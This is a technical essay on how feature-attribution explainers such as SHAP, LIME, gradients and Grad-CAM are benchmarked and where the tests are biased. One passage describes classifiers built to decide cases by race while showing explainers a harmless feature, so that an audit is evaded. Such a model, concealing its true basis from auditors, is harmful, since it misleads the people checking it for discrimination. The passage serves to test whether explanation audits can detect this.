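1. For each row, take the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores.
2. Find the $k$ rows closest to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's decision on the row from its decisions on these neighbours.
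4. Report the share of rows for which this prediction is right.

Repeating the test for every $n$ takes the whole ranking into account. The published algorithm doesn't exclude a row from its own neighbours, but an implementation should, because with $k = 1$ every explanation would otherwise score almost perfectly.

In one of the paper's examples, the data form four clusters centred on (±2, ±2), and the model outputs 1 when $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For the row (2, 2), nearly all neighbours on $x_1$ have the same model output as the row, while neighbours on $x_2$ are evenly split between the two outputs, so AXE correctly scores an explanation that names $x_1$ higher than one that names $x_2$. The prediction gap is zero for both features until the noise is large enough to make $x_1$ negative, and noise that large often produces points outside the clusters. The gradient at (2, 2) is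 also zero for both features.

Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on models built to mislead explainers. These models use a protected feature such as race to decide real cases, but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use, so that LIME or SHAP names a harmless feature instead. The researchers wrote the correct and false explanations by hand and compared their scores for ten such models on three datasets. AXE scored the correct explanation higher every time, at 0.955 to 1.000 against 0.680 to 0.765 for the false ones. The prediction gap for top-ranked features was right for seven of the ten models, and the version for low-ranked features was right for three.

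A single feature decides every real case in these models, which makes the task easy for AXE, but correlated features are harder. Suppose a model outputs 1 when $x_1$ is positive and ignores $x_2$, and the two features are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8. An explanation that names $x_2$ still recovers about 80 per cent of the model's decisions when there are many neighbours. Similarly, if postcode closely tracks race, AXE will give a high score to an explanation that attributes a race-based decision to postcode.

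### AXE still takes sides between slopes and contributions

Suppose a model approves an applicant when $1.1x_1 + x_2$ is positive, and the features are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the applicant (0.1, 2), the gradient ranks $x_1$ first, while SHAP's scores of (0.11, 2) rank $x_2$ first. The model approves about 54 per cent of applicants with the same $x_1$, compared with 97 per cent of those with the same $x_2$. AXE therefore scores SHAP higher here, because a feature close to its average does little to predict the model's decision, however steep the slope.

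Contributions can also score badly on AXE, because it ignores their signs. Suppose the model approves applicants when $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ is positive, so an applicant with (−2, 1.2, 1.2) is approved. SHAP correctly gives $x_1$ a negative score, the largest of the three in magnitude, but only 8 per cent of applicants with the same $x_1$ are approved. With $n = 1$, AXE would count this correct attribution as a failure.

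Rawal and colleagues report AXE scores for one patient whom a network classified as diabetic. Each score is the share of five neighbours, found using the explainer's top four features, that had the same prediction as the patient. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. This order would be expected if AXE gave higher scores to explanations based on contributions, but one patient is weak evidence. They also ran AXE on four OpenXAI datasets with explainers from both families, and drew no conclusion about which family did better.

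### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use the sizes and signs of the scores as well as their order. They explain a sample of training rows and turn the attributions into a predictor:

1. For each feature, sort the explained rows by the feature's value into 20 bins of roughly equal size.
2. Average the feature's attribution scores in each bin, and join the averages with straight lines to form a curve $c_j$.
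3. For a new row, read off every feature's curve at the row's value and add up the readings:

$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

4. Compare $g(x)$ with the model's output on rows that the explainer never saw.

The only fitted value is the constant $\alpha_0$, which matches the average output. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 if the predictor reproduces the model exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average output.

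The procedure uses SHAP's scores directly. LIME, run here without its default binning, returns slopes $\beta_j$, which Selbæk and Hammer convert to contributions relative to the feature's average, $\beta_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$. They also include two kinds of curve that describe the whole model. Partial dependence gives the average output when the analyst sets one feature to each value in turn. Accumulated local effects add up small changes in the output along the feature's range.

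The tests used 13 real datasets with random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The table gives the average $R^2$. The second column of scores comes from fitting a separate multiplier to each curve. The last column comes from shuffling each curve's values, which keeps their sizes but destroys their link with the feature.

| Source of the curves | Added as they are | Rescaled | Shuffled |
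|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |
| The model's own output, binned | – | 0.781 | – |

LIME comes last mainly because its regression penalises large coefficients and so understates the features' effects. Rescaling corrects much of this and reduces SHAP's lead from 0.258 to 0.061. A third way of using LIME, averaging the predictions of nearby local models, scores only 0.463. The same LIME explanations thus score between 0.463 and 0.762, depending on the conversion.

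Selbæk and Hammer attribute SHAP's lead to dependence between features. They prove that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive approximation of a model. SHAP was slightly behind partial dependence, by 0.005, on five synthetic datasets with independent features. It was ahead on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by 0.096 on average. Rescaling cuts that lead to 0.018, so most of it also depends on the size of the curves. SHAP has an advantage here because its scores for each row must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.

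Only SHAP and LIME need the binning step, so the last row of the table is a control for it. This control bins the model's outputs without using any explanation. Selbæk and Hammer write that every explanation method beats this control, but their table of controls leaves out LIME, whose rescaled score is lower than the control's.

The control is also equivalent to a very poor attribution. Suppose an explainer divides the difference between each output and the average equally among all the features. Its curves would have the same shapes as the control's, so after rescaling it would also score 0.781 and beat LIME, even though it doesn't identify which features matter. Rescaling is fairer to an explainer whose scores are too small, but it can also reward scores that carry information only about the output.

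A related shortcut predicts a new row's output from the total attributions of nearby rows, giving closer rows more weight. This doesn't test SHAP's individual scores at all, because the prediction depends only on their totals, which equal the model's outputs minus their average. Made-up scores with the same totals would do equally well.

### What adding a gradient-based explainer would require

The comparison includes no gradient-based explainer. Two of its four kinds of model are made of decision trees, which have no useful gradient, so comparing gradient-based with gradient-free explainers would require using the neural networks and support vector machines. Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients could be added unchanged because they return contributions. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad return slopes, which would need to be converted to contributions in one of at least two ways.

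The conversion used for LIME can misstate a feature's contribution even when the slope is correct. Take $f(x) = x^2$, where $x$ has an average of zero. The slope at $x$ is $2x$, and multiplying it by $x$ gives a converted score of $2x^2$, twice the true contribution relative to zero. If this score is used to predict the output, and both are centred, the prediction error is as large as the variation in the output, so $R^2$ is 0.

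The second adds up the slopes along the feature's range:

$$c(x) = \int_0^x 2u \, du = x^2$$

This gives an $R^2$ of 1. The gradient is the same in both cases, so the conversion alone raises its score from the bottom of the scale to the top. SHAP would score 1 without conversion. A tester who applied LIME's rule to the plain gradient could conclude that gradients carry no information about this model, even though they determine it up to a constant.

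With several features, the second method would average the slopes of rows with similar values, then add up the averages. Accumulated local effects work in essentially the same way for a smooth model. Their score of 0.713 therefore roughly indicates how the plain gradient might do, although half of the models used to get that score were tree ensembles.

### What an additive rule can and cannot reward

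Tests that add up scores favour attributions that are supposed to sum to the output. They favour SHAP and Integrated Gradients over LIME and the plain gradient. Each pair includes one gradient-free and one gradient-based method, so the bias doesn't favour either family as a whole.

The rule also misses interactions. If $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ and the features are independent with averages of zero, SHAP gives each feature half the product. At (2, 3) the scores are (3, 3), which correctly add up to 6. But among rows with $x_1 = 2$, positive and negative values of $x_2$ cancel, so the curve for $x_1$ is flat. The curve for $x_2$ is flat for the same reason, so $R^2$ is 0. Selbæk and Hammer accept this limit because a more flexible predictor could learn things about the model that the explanation doesn't contain.

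The curves can predict new rows only because the rule assumes that effects add up and change gradually between bins. Any method of predicting new rows adds assumptions of this kind. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results from one explanation to any finite number, showing that the explanations still don't restrict the model's behaviour elsewhere if the model may be arbitrarily complex.

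A different prediction task can reverse the ranking. Bilodeau and colleagues study simple models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$. Take $n = 2$ and $a = 1$, with reference values of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers. The output at 1 is 0 and the average output over the reference values is 0.64, so SHAP's score is −0.64. Adding this score to the average gives the output exactly. But the slope at 1 is +1, so it would be wrong to infer from the negative score that raising $x$ would lower the output. If $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sign of SHAP's score disagrees with the slope about 31 per cent of the time.

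A tester can build a counterpart for slopes without altering any inputs, by comparing pairs of similar real rows. For two such rows $x$ and $y$, the attribution at $x$ should predict the difference in output:

$$f(y) - f(x) \approx a(x) \cdot (y - x)$$

This test is Yeh and colleagues' infidelity score, computed from differences between real rows instead of artificial ones. It would work best on large datasets, where rows have close neighbours. It favours slopes as clearly as the additive rule favours contributions, so running both tests, with and without converting the scores, would show how much of an explainer's result comes from the task.

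### People judging a classifier from heatmaps

People can also make the predictions. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment with graduates in information or communication technology. The final sample was 168 people according to the methods section and 166 according to the abstract. Each participant saw maps from only one explainer: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME.

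In each of 12 trials, participants saw three photographs of one ImageNet class with their heatmaps. They estimated what percentage of that class a ResNet50 network classified correctly, then judged which of six more photographs it would get right. The table gives the average errors and three of the seven mathematical measures the researchers computed for the same heatmaps.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
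|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated accuracy, percentage points (lower is better) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs (lower) | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box (higher) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than both alternatives, but for single photographs its advantage was significant only over LIME. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups. Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical measures, so the maps that scored best weren't the most useful to people.

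Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation both use gradients, but they didn't differ significantly from LIME in the same way. LIME was the only gradient-free explainer in the study, so its result can't represent all gradient-free explainers. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped. Someone who gave the same sensible estimate for every class might have done as well.

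Within each group, Kares and colleagues checked whether maps with better scores led to better estimates. Better deletion scores were associated with more accurate estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores were associated with less accurate ones for LIME. These associations rest on only 12 classes, and the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it probably overstates their certainty.

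### Do people reward faithful maps or tidy ones?

The instructions in this experiment encouraged participants to judge plausibility. Participants were told that highlights on an animal's distinctive features suggest a classifier that works well, and that highlights elsewhere may mean poor performance. To continue, they had to correctly answer a comprehension question about this rule. But a classifier can be accurate because it uses the background, like the one in the RISE paper that recognises cars partly by the road. A faithful map of such a classifier would lead participants to underestimate it, while a map that always outlined the object would make every classifier look good.

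The maps were also presented differently. Grad-CAM's appeared over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's over a faint one, and guided backpropagation's without one. Every participant also saw the original photograph above the map, but Kares and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have made Grad-CAM easier to use. Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse, as *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) notes, so they show a few broad regions instead of many thin edges. People may find such maps easier to read whether or not they describe the model better, so a fair comparison would have to control for resolution.

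Some studies choose explainers for their tidy maps before the experiment starts. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) considered seven explainers, including LIME and RISE. They kept SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM because these gave the simplest maps while focusing on vehicles. They therefore did not test whether the noisier maps were useful.

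Their study did include a group without maps. Participants with machine-learning experience decided which of two models was more likely to classify a photograph correctly. The group without maps was right 67.8 per cent of the time. With SmoothGrad maps on the practice examples only, accuracy was 80.0 per cent, but with maps on the test photographs as well it was 48.9 per cent. With Grad-CAM maps, accuracy in the same two conditions was 68.6 and 66.7 per cent. Even artificial maps designed to point to the answer reached only 75.6 per cent. None of these results differed significantly from the group without maps after correction for multiple comparisons. The study was small, with margins of error of about 10 percentage points, so it could have missed moderate benefits.

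Other studies also suggest that differences between explainers will be hard to detect. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people notice features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output on new images. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) concludes that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results of user studies, while factors related to the explanations had surprisingly little effect.

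A map can also help people predict a model's output without describing how the model reached it. Im and colleagues describe an explainer that highlights the top half of a photograph whenever the model detects a bird, and the bottom half whenever it doesn't. Anyone who learns this code can predict the model's output perfectly. Showing maps only on practice examples prevents this, because people then have to predict new cases without them. Selbæk and Hammer's test is similarly protected because they compute no explanations for the test rows.

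AXE doesn't have this protection, because it uses each row's own explanation to predict that row. Suppose a dataset has ten independent features that the model ignores, and the model's decisions are evenly split. Neighbours on any one of these features then predict a given decision correctly about half the time. An explainer with access to the decision can search the ten features for one whose neighbours predict it correctly, and will fail for only about one row in 1,000. With $n = 1$, it would get a nearly perfect score by selecting features that have no effect on the model.

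## What else must be equal, and how should results be combined?

In their experiment, Kares and colleagues showed Grad-CAM's maps over a clear photograph and LIME's over a faint one, so the display may have influenced the result as much as the explainer did. Tests without human participants also have settings that can favor one explainer, whatever the test measures.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) publish their settings in full in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They trained image classifiers to rely on the object in a picture instead of a shortcut, such as a coloured patch in the corner, and examined the results with three gradient-based and three gradient-free explainers. The table gives the main settings.

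| Explainer | Unit that gets a score | Model runs per explanation | Removed at each step of the removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pixel | 1, with a backward pass | 5% of pixels |
| SmoothGrad | Pixel | 64, with backward passes | 5% of pixels |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel | 64 steps, with backward passes | 5% of pixels |
| Occlusion | Patch of 12 × 12 pixels, moved 8 at a time | 1 per patch | 5% of pixels |
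| LIME | Superpixel (32 requested) | 256 | 1 superpixel |
| SHAP | The same superpixels | 512 | 1 superpixel |

All six explain the same output, the score of the predicted class before the softmax (the step that turns class scores into probabilities). Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LIME use zero on normalised images as their reference value, and so does one version of the removal test. The scored unit, the number of runs and the removal step differ between explainers, and readers comparing the families should look for such differences first.

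The removal step affects the size of the score. The test removes features from the top of the ranking and, separately, from the bottom, and checks after each step whether the predicted class has survived. Let $t_k$ be 1 if the class survives $k$ steps from the top and $b_k$ be 1 if it survives $k$ steps from the bottom, and let both be 0 otherwise. Early steps count most. With $n$ steps in all, step $k$ has the weight $w_k$, and the score is

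$$w_1(b_1 - t_1) + \dots + w_n(b_n - t_n), \qquad w_k = \left(1 - \frac{k-1}{n}\right)^3$$

The weights add up to about 5.5 for the 20 steps of a pixel map and 8.5 for 32 superpixels, so by this formula LIME and SHAP can reach higher scores. Dembinsky and colleagues compared each explainer with itself under different kinds of training, so this difference doesn't matter for their comparisons. Anyone using the scores to rank the six explainers would first have to divide each score by the sum of its weights, unless the software already does so.

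### Pixels or regions?

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, presents LATEC, a benchmark that scores 17 explainers with 20 measures on images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (objects described by points in space). On images, occlusion ranks third of the 17 when the test replaces square patches and fifth when it removes superpixels, but 15th and 16th on two tests that remove small groups of pixels. Klein and colleagues attribute this difference to the similarity between occlusion and the patch test, which both replace whole regions.

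Explainers that produce coarse maps also perform similarly when they belong to different families. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) tested explainers on eight image datasets (14 explainers according to its text, 17 according to its table). On photographs, LIME and SHAP performed much like Grad-CAM and its relatives. So did XRAI, which uses gradients but scores segments of the image. Explainers with finer maps, such as DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, did better than this group on some measures and worse on others. Since XRAI needs gradients and LIME doesn't, map coarseness explains the pattern better than access to gradients does.

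To equalise resolution, a tester can fix one set of regions, score each region once per explainer, and remove those same regions in the test. Averaging pixel scores to get region scores can misrank regions of different sizes. Suppose region A has 100 pixels and contributes 2 to the output, while region B has 20 pixels and contributes 1. Integrated Gradients might give each pixel in A a score of 0.02 and each pixel in B a score of 0.05. Averaging then ranks B first, although removing A lowers the output more. LIME might correctly score the regions 2 and 1. If the software copies each region's score to all its pixels, averaging leaves the scores unchanged, and LIME ranks A first.

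The segment tests of Gevaert and colleagues average the pixel scores within each region, which can penalise fine maps when regions differ in size. Adding up the scores instead solves this for Integrated Gradients. For LIME and SHAP, the tester should first divide each superpixel's score by its number of pixels, so that the sum restores the original score. Comparing regions discards any detail within them, so a user who needs that detail should compare the fine-grained explainers separately.

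### Which layer does the map explain?

Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, because it treats the last convolutional layer as its input. This makes its task easier, since the earlier layers have already turned pixels into features that resemble objects. Rao and colleagues used ML-Att to test how much this matters. ML-Att applies every explainer at the same layers (the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer), treating the network before the chosen layer as preprocessing and explaining the rest.

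Rao and colleagues used their ordinary grids of four photographs, where an even spread of credit scores 0.25. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input scored little better than 0.25 at the input, but at the last layer they did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did poorly everywhere except near the last layer, and its median score at the input was below 0.25. These trends held for all seven networks in the study.

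Some of Grad-CAM's usual advantage comes from its coarse maps. To check whether explainers applied at the input succeed on the same grids as Grad-CAM at the last layer, Rao and colleagues computed the rank correlation between their localisation scores. They repeated this after blurring the input-level maps with a kernel 129 pixels wide, on grids 448 pixels wide.

| Explainer at the input | Network | Correlation with Grad-CAM, no blur | With blur |
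|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Gradient times input | VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Batch normalisation seems to cause the weak effect for gradient times input on ResNet152. It recentres the values passed between layers, which scrambles the signs of the contributions. Adding batch normalisation to VGG19 removed most of the benefit of blurring there too.

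Occlusion also improved at later layers of the ordinary grid test, while RISE did poorly at all of them. But altering an inner layer requires access to the network's internals, which users of gradient-free explainers may not have, so the input is the natural layer for comparing the two families. A comparison that includes Grad-CAM should also apply Integrated Gradients at the last layer, to separate the effect of the layer from that of the explainer.

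### Signs and outputs

An attribution can contain negative scores, for features that count against the predicted class. Take $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with zero as the reference value. The output is 2, and the contributions are (3, −2, 1). If a deletion test ranks features by signed score, it removes $x_1$, then $x_3$, then $x_2$, and the output becomes −1, then −2, then 0. If it ranks them by absolute value, it removes $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$, and the output becomes −1, then 1, then 0. The signed ranking scores better, although both rankings use the same attribution.

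Dembinsky and colleagues take absolute values for the three gradient-based explainers but describe no such step for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. If those three kept their signs, a removal test that starts with the highest scores would favour them.

The sign of a slope can differ from the sign of a contribution, so keeping the signs for every explainer isn't enough. For $f(x) = -2x$ at $x = -1$, the output is 2 and the slope is −2. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 2, so the contribution is +2. A tester should therefore convert slopes to contributions before using their signs in a removal test. If the test counts changes in either direction, the tester should use absolute values for all explainers.

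LATEC and the grid tests of Rao and colleagues use only positive scores, which can favour explainers that suppress negative evidence. On the grids, layer-wise relevance propagation did best at every layer when it used a rule that passes back only positive contributions. With settings that gave little or no extra weight to positive contributions, it localised poorly at the input. Rao and colleagues conclude that the method scored highly partly because the positive-only rule leaves negative contributions at inner layers out of the map.

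The choice between class score and probability can also change the ranking. Suppose two classes have scores $z_1 = 3x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = 3x_1 - x_2$, and the input is (1, 1). An explanation of $z_1$ ranks $x_1$ first. The probability of the first class depends only on the difference between the scores, which is $2x_2$, so $x_1$ has no effect on it. Setting $x_1$ to zero leaves the probability at 0.88, while setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it to 0.5. A deletion test that tracks the probability would therefore penalize a correct explanation of $z_1$.

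Default settings can create this mismatch between the families. Stassin and colleagues note that the original plain gradient differentiates the score before the softmax, while RISE weights its masks by probabilities, so a deletion test on probabilities suits RISE. Every explainer should instead explain the output that the test measures. If the test measures whether the decision changes, they should explain the margin between the predicted class and its closest rival.

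### Model runs and tuning

A small budget mainly hurts explainers that estimate many scores from random samples. LATEC gives Integrated Gradients 30 steps and Expected Gradients 40 samples, but LIME and SHAP only 10 samples each. On images, LIME and SHAP score squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 196 squares, and ten samples can't determine 196 scores. For images, LATEC fits the scores with lasso regression, a penalised method that can give at most ten squares a nonzero score from ten samples. The other squares, about 95 per cent of the image, are tied at zero, so their order in a removal test is arbitrary.

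Dembinsky and colleagues allow more sampling, with 512 samples for about 32 superpixels. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, their 64 gradients for SmoothGrad are equivalent to 192 forward passes, compared with 256 for LIME and 512 for SHAP.

There are two reasonable ways to equalise the budget. A user with limited computing time needs to compare explainers at equal compute, which will usually favour the gradient-based ones. Someone who wants to know whether an explainer measures the right thing should increase its samples until its scores stop changing, however much compute that takes. A plot of the test score against the number of model runs shows both results. Stability tests also need a separate budget for the search.

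Some explainers also have more settings to tune than others. The plain gradient has almost none, while LIME has its superpixels, sample size, penalty and distance weighting. Unsuitable defaults put LIME at a disadvantage, but choosing the best of many settings by test score gives it an unfair advantage. Klein and colleagues and Dembinsky and colleagues avoided selecting by test score and instead chose settings by looking at a few example maps. That could still favour explainers whose maps become tidy under some setting, since a tidy map may look more convincing than a faithful one.

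Klein and colleagues tested three settings each for Expected Gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and most of the measures didn't change significantly. They ran no such check for LIME or SHAP, where the small sample makes one more important. They also adjusted the parameters of some measures when the explainers' scores barely differed. They did this before ranking anything, but looking for settings that separate explainers can make a real tie look like a difference.

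To equalise tuning, a tester can try the same number of settings for each explainer on a separate set of images and choose among them by the same criterion. Publishing the range of results across those settings would show whether an explainer's rank depends on the setting. When Rao and colleagues compared their blurring with SmoothGrad, they used SmoothGrad's best noise level between 1 and 30 per cent, so a badly chosen noise level can't account for SmoothGrad's lower score.

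### How far do the measures agree?

Once the settings match, the tester still has to choose the measures. Large benchmarks often divide them into faithfulness, robustness (here called stability) and complexity (how concise a map is). Stassin and colleagues compared how 14 measures ranked the same explainers and dummy maps. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

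Tau was between 0.88 and 1.0 for two stability measures and between 0.94 and 1.0 for two complexity measures, so using both measures in either pair adds very little. But no two faithfulness measures were significantly correlated on every model and dataset when black was the reference value. One pair had correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 on the two ImageNet networks, but its correlation on CIFAR-10 was not significant.

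LATEC tested whether the 11 faithfulness measures ranked an explainer more similarly than would be expected by chance. For images, they did so in 44 per cent of cases on average. They did so in every case for Expected Gradients, 78 per cent for SHAP, 56 per cent for LIME and none for occlusion. When the measures agreed on SHAP or LIME, they mostly ranked it low.

Gevaert and colleagues also found low correlations between most measures. Changing only the reference value mattered less. On ImageNet, versions of deletion with different reference values had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87, and versions of insertion had correlations of 0.54 to 0.89. The researchers conclude that such versions are largely redundant. This seems to conflict with the experiment in which SHAP was best with a black reference value and worse than random with a white one.

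The two results are compatible, because Gevaert and colleagues computed the correlations across images for each explainer and then averaged over explainers. Suppose explainer A scores 1, 2 and 3 on three images with a black reference value, and B scores 2, 3 and 4. With a white reference value, A scores 3, 4 and 5, and B scores 1, 2 and 3. Each explainer's black and white scores correlate perfectly, but the better explainer changes from B to A. A tester who wants to know whether two measures are redundant for choosing an explainer has to correlate the rankings of explainers, as Stassin and colleagues did.

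### Where do gradient-free explainers rank?

The table gives average ranks from LATEC, where a lower rank is better. LATEC ranked 17 explainers for images and scans but 14 for point clouds, so the middle rank is 9 in the first two columns and 7.5 in the third.

| Explainer | Needs gradients? | Faithfulness, images | Faithfulness, scans | Faithfulness, point clouds | Stability, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
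| DeepSHAP | Yes | 4.8 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Expected Gradients | Yes | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Plain gradient | Yes | 10.7 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Occlusion | No | 9.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| SHAP | No | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 14.5 |
| LIME | No | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 14.5 |

Klein and colleagues advise against LIME and SHAP for high-dimensional data. The image results don't show that gradient-free explainers do badly in general, since occlusion, which is also gradient-free, ranks above the plain gradient for faithfulness. A mismatch with the tests doesn't explain the low ranks of LIME and SHAP either, because nine of the 11 faithfulness measures replace features, which should suit both methods. DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, which use gradients to help estimate quantities close to SHAP's, rank near the top. This suggests that SHAP ranks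 low because ten samples are too few to estimate its scores well.

The results for point clouds complicate this explanation. LIME has the best average rank of all the explainers there, although it uses only ten samples to score 1,024 points, an even worse ratio than on images. Ten samples are too few to order 1,024 points accurately, so the measures may be poor at recognising a bad ordering. LATEC doesn't include a baseline of random scores, which would have shown whether an uninformative map could do as well.

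For scans, three of the 11 faithfulness measures rank the explainers in the same order, and LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM take places 3 to 8 in the order the table lists them. This could happen if the explainers' scores were tied and the software ranked them in the order they were listed. Without those three measures, the average rank would be 11.0 for LIME and 10.6 for SHAP instead of 8.8 for both.

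Benchmarks seem to give conflicting evidence about whether rankings carry over to other data. Klein and colleagues found only minor differences between datasets of the same type. LIME's average faithfulness rank was 13 on ImageNet, 14 on retinal scans and 13 on satellite images, while the plain gradient's was 8, 12 and 9. Gevaert and colleagues found that results varied strongly between datasets. DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, which needs less computation, on 60 to 80 per cent of ImageNet images by most measures, but lost on most MNIST digits by almost all measures.

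Part of the explanation is that LATEC's ranks average over many measures, which hides changes in any one of them. Gevaert and colleagues also use datasets ranging from tiny grey digits to full photographs, while LATEC's image datasets are all high-resolution. Even in LATEC, the type of network matters for some explainers. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, ranks fourth of 14 for faithfulness on convolutional networks and 14th of 17 on transformers. Users should therefore rerun a benchmark on their own model and data, especially if their images are much smaller than the benchmark's or their network is of a different type.

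### How an average can choose the winner

An overall average depends on which measures the tester includes. Take the earlier model $f(x) = 5x_1 + x_2$ at (0.2, 4), with zero as the reference value. The plain gradient ranks $x_1$ first and SHAP ranks $x_2$ first. Suppose a benchmark scores only each explainer's top-ranked feature, using three measures of local sensitivity and one of removal effect, and rescales each measure so that the better feature gets 1 and the other 0.

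| Measure | Result for $x_1$ | Result for $x_2$ | Plain gradient | SHAP | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the largest coefficient (higher is better) | Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Smallest change that lowers the output by 0.5 (lower) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average output change after noise of 0.1 (higher) | 0.4 | 0.08 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fall in output when the feature is set to zero (higher) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
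| Average | | | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The plain gradient has the best average, and SHAP does worse than a random choice even though it answers the removal question as well as possible. Their averages would be swapped if there were one measure of local sensitivity and three of removal. Averaging ranks instead of scores gives the same winners. The second and third measures of local sensitivity add no information to the first, because all three depend only on the coefficients, but they give local sensitivity three times the weight.

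Real benchmarks can have this composition. OpenXAI's six comparisons with coefficients and its prediction gap nearly all favour local sensitivity, so averaging them would favour the plain gradient. Nine of LATEC's 11 faithfulness measures tend to favour removal instead.

Giving each question equal weight doesn't solve the problem, because the plain gradient and SHAP would both average 0.5 and look no better than random, although each is perfect for one of the two questions. An overall average is useful only if a user wants a mixture of both and can say how much each matters.

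### What a comparison should report

The following practice would let readers see what a result depends on:

1. State the question behind each measure, such as local sensitivity, removal effect with a named reference value, credit given to ignored features, prediction of new cases, or stability. "Faithfulness" is too broad, because it covers measures that favour different explainers by design.
2. Report each group separately, without an overall winner. Within a group, show the individual measures or average only those that ask the same question, and check that near-copies don't dominate the average.
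3. Include random scores in every test. For images, use both scattered pixels and regions of the same size as the explainers' regions, because removal tests treat the two very differently.
4. List the settings for each explainer: scored unit, layer, treatment of signs, explained output, reference value, model runs and tuning.
5. Give the uncertainty from the choice of images, from the explainer's random draws and from training the model again. Compare explainers on the same images.

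Even a large benchmark can test explainers on too few images to rank them reliably. LATEC produced 378,000 scores, but it used only 50 images for each combination of explainer, measure, dataset and model. If one explainer beats another on 60 per cent of 50 images, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the two could be equally good. With the 256 images per dataset that Gevaert and colleagues used, the margin is 6 points. LATEC reports how much an explainer's rank varies between measures, which shows where the measures disagree but not how much the ranks would change with other images.

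Gevaert and colleagues already include several of these elements in their guidelines. They recommend choosing a baseline, selecting measures in a small pilot study, discarding explainers that fail a basic check, running the full benchmark, testing each explainer against the baseline, and finally comparing the best ones in pairs. For the last step, they report the share of images on which one explainer beats the other, which is easier to interpret than a difference in scores.

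They use a pilot study to find measures that rank explainers consistently across images and correlate little with each other. In the example above, the second criterion could remove two of the three measures of local sensitivity, provided the tester correlates rankings of explainers. The first criterion doesn't protect against bias, since a measure can favour the same family of explainers on every image. Measures have to be grouped by the question they address before this selection, or the selection might leave out a question that the user cares about.

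The basic check replaces the model's weights with random ones and recomputes the explanation. If the new map resembles the old one, the explanation evidently depends little on what the model has learned. XRAI passed on MNIST but failed on other datasets, so the check has to be repeated for each model. Gevaert and colleagues cite work suggesting that the check favours noisy maps, such as those from gradients, because two noisy maps rarely resemble each other. Even an explainer that assigned random scores would pass. The check can therefore identify a bad explainer but can't rank those that pass.

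When Gevaert and colleagues applied their guidelines to ImageNet, they compared SHAP directly with Grad-CAM. Most of the differences weren't significant, and of the measures that did show a significant difference, some favored SHAP and others favored Grad-CAM. They continued with Grad-CAM because it takes much less computation. That is a sound reason for someone with access to the network's internals, but a user who can only query the model can't run Grad-CAM.
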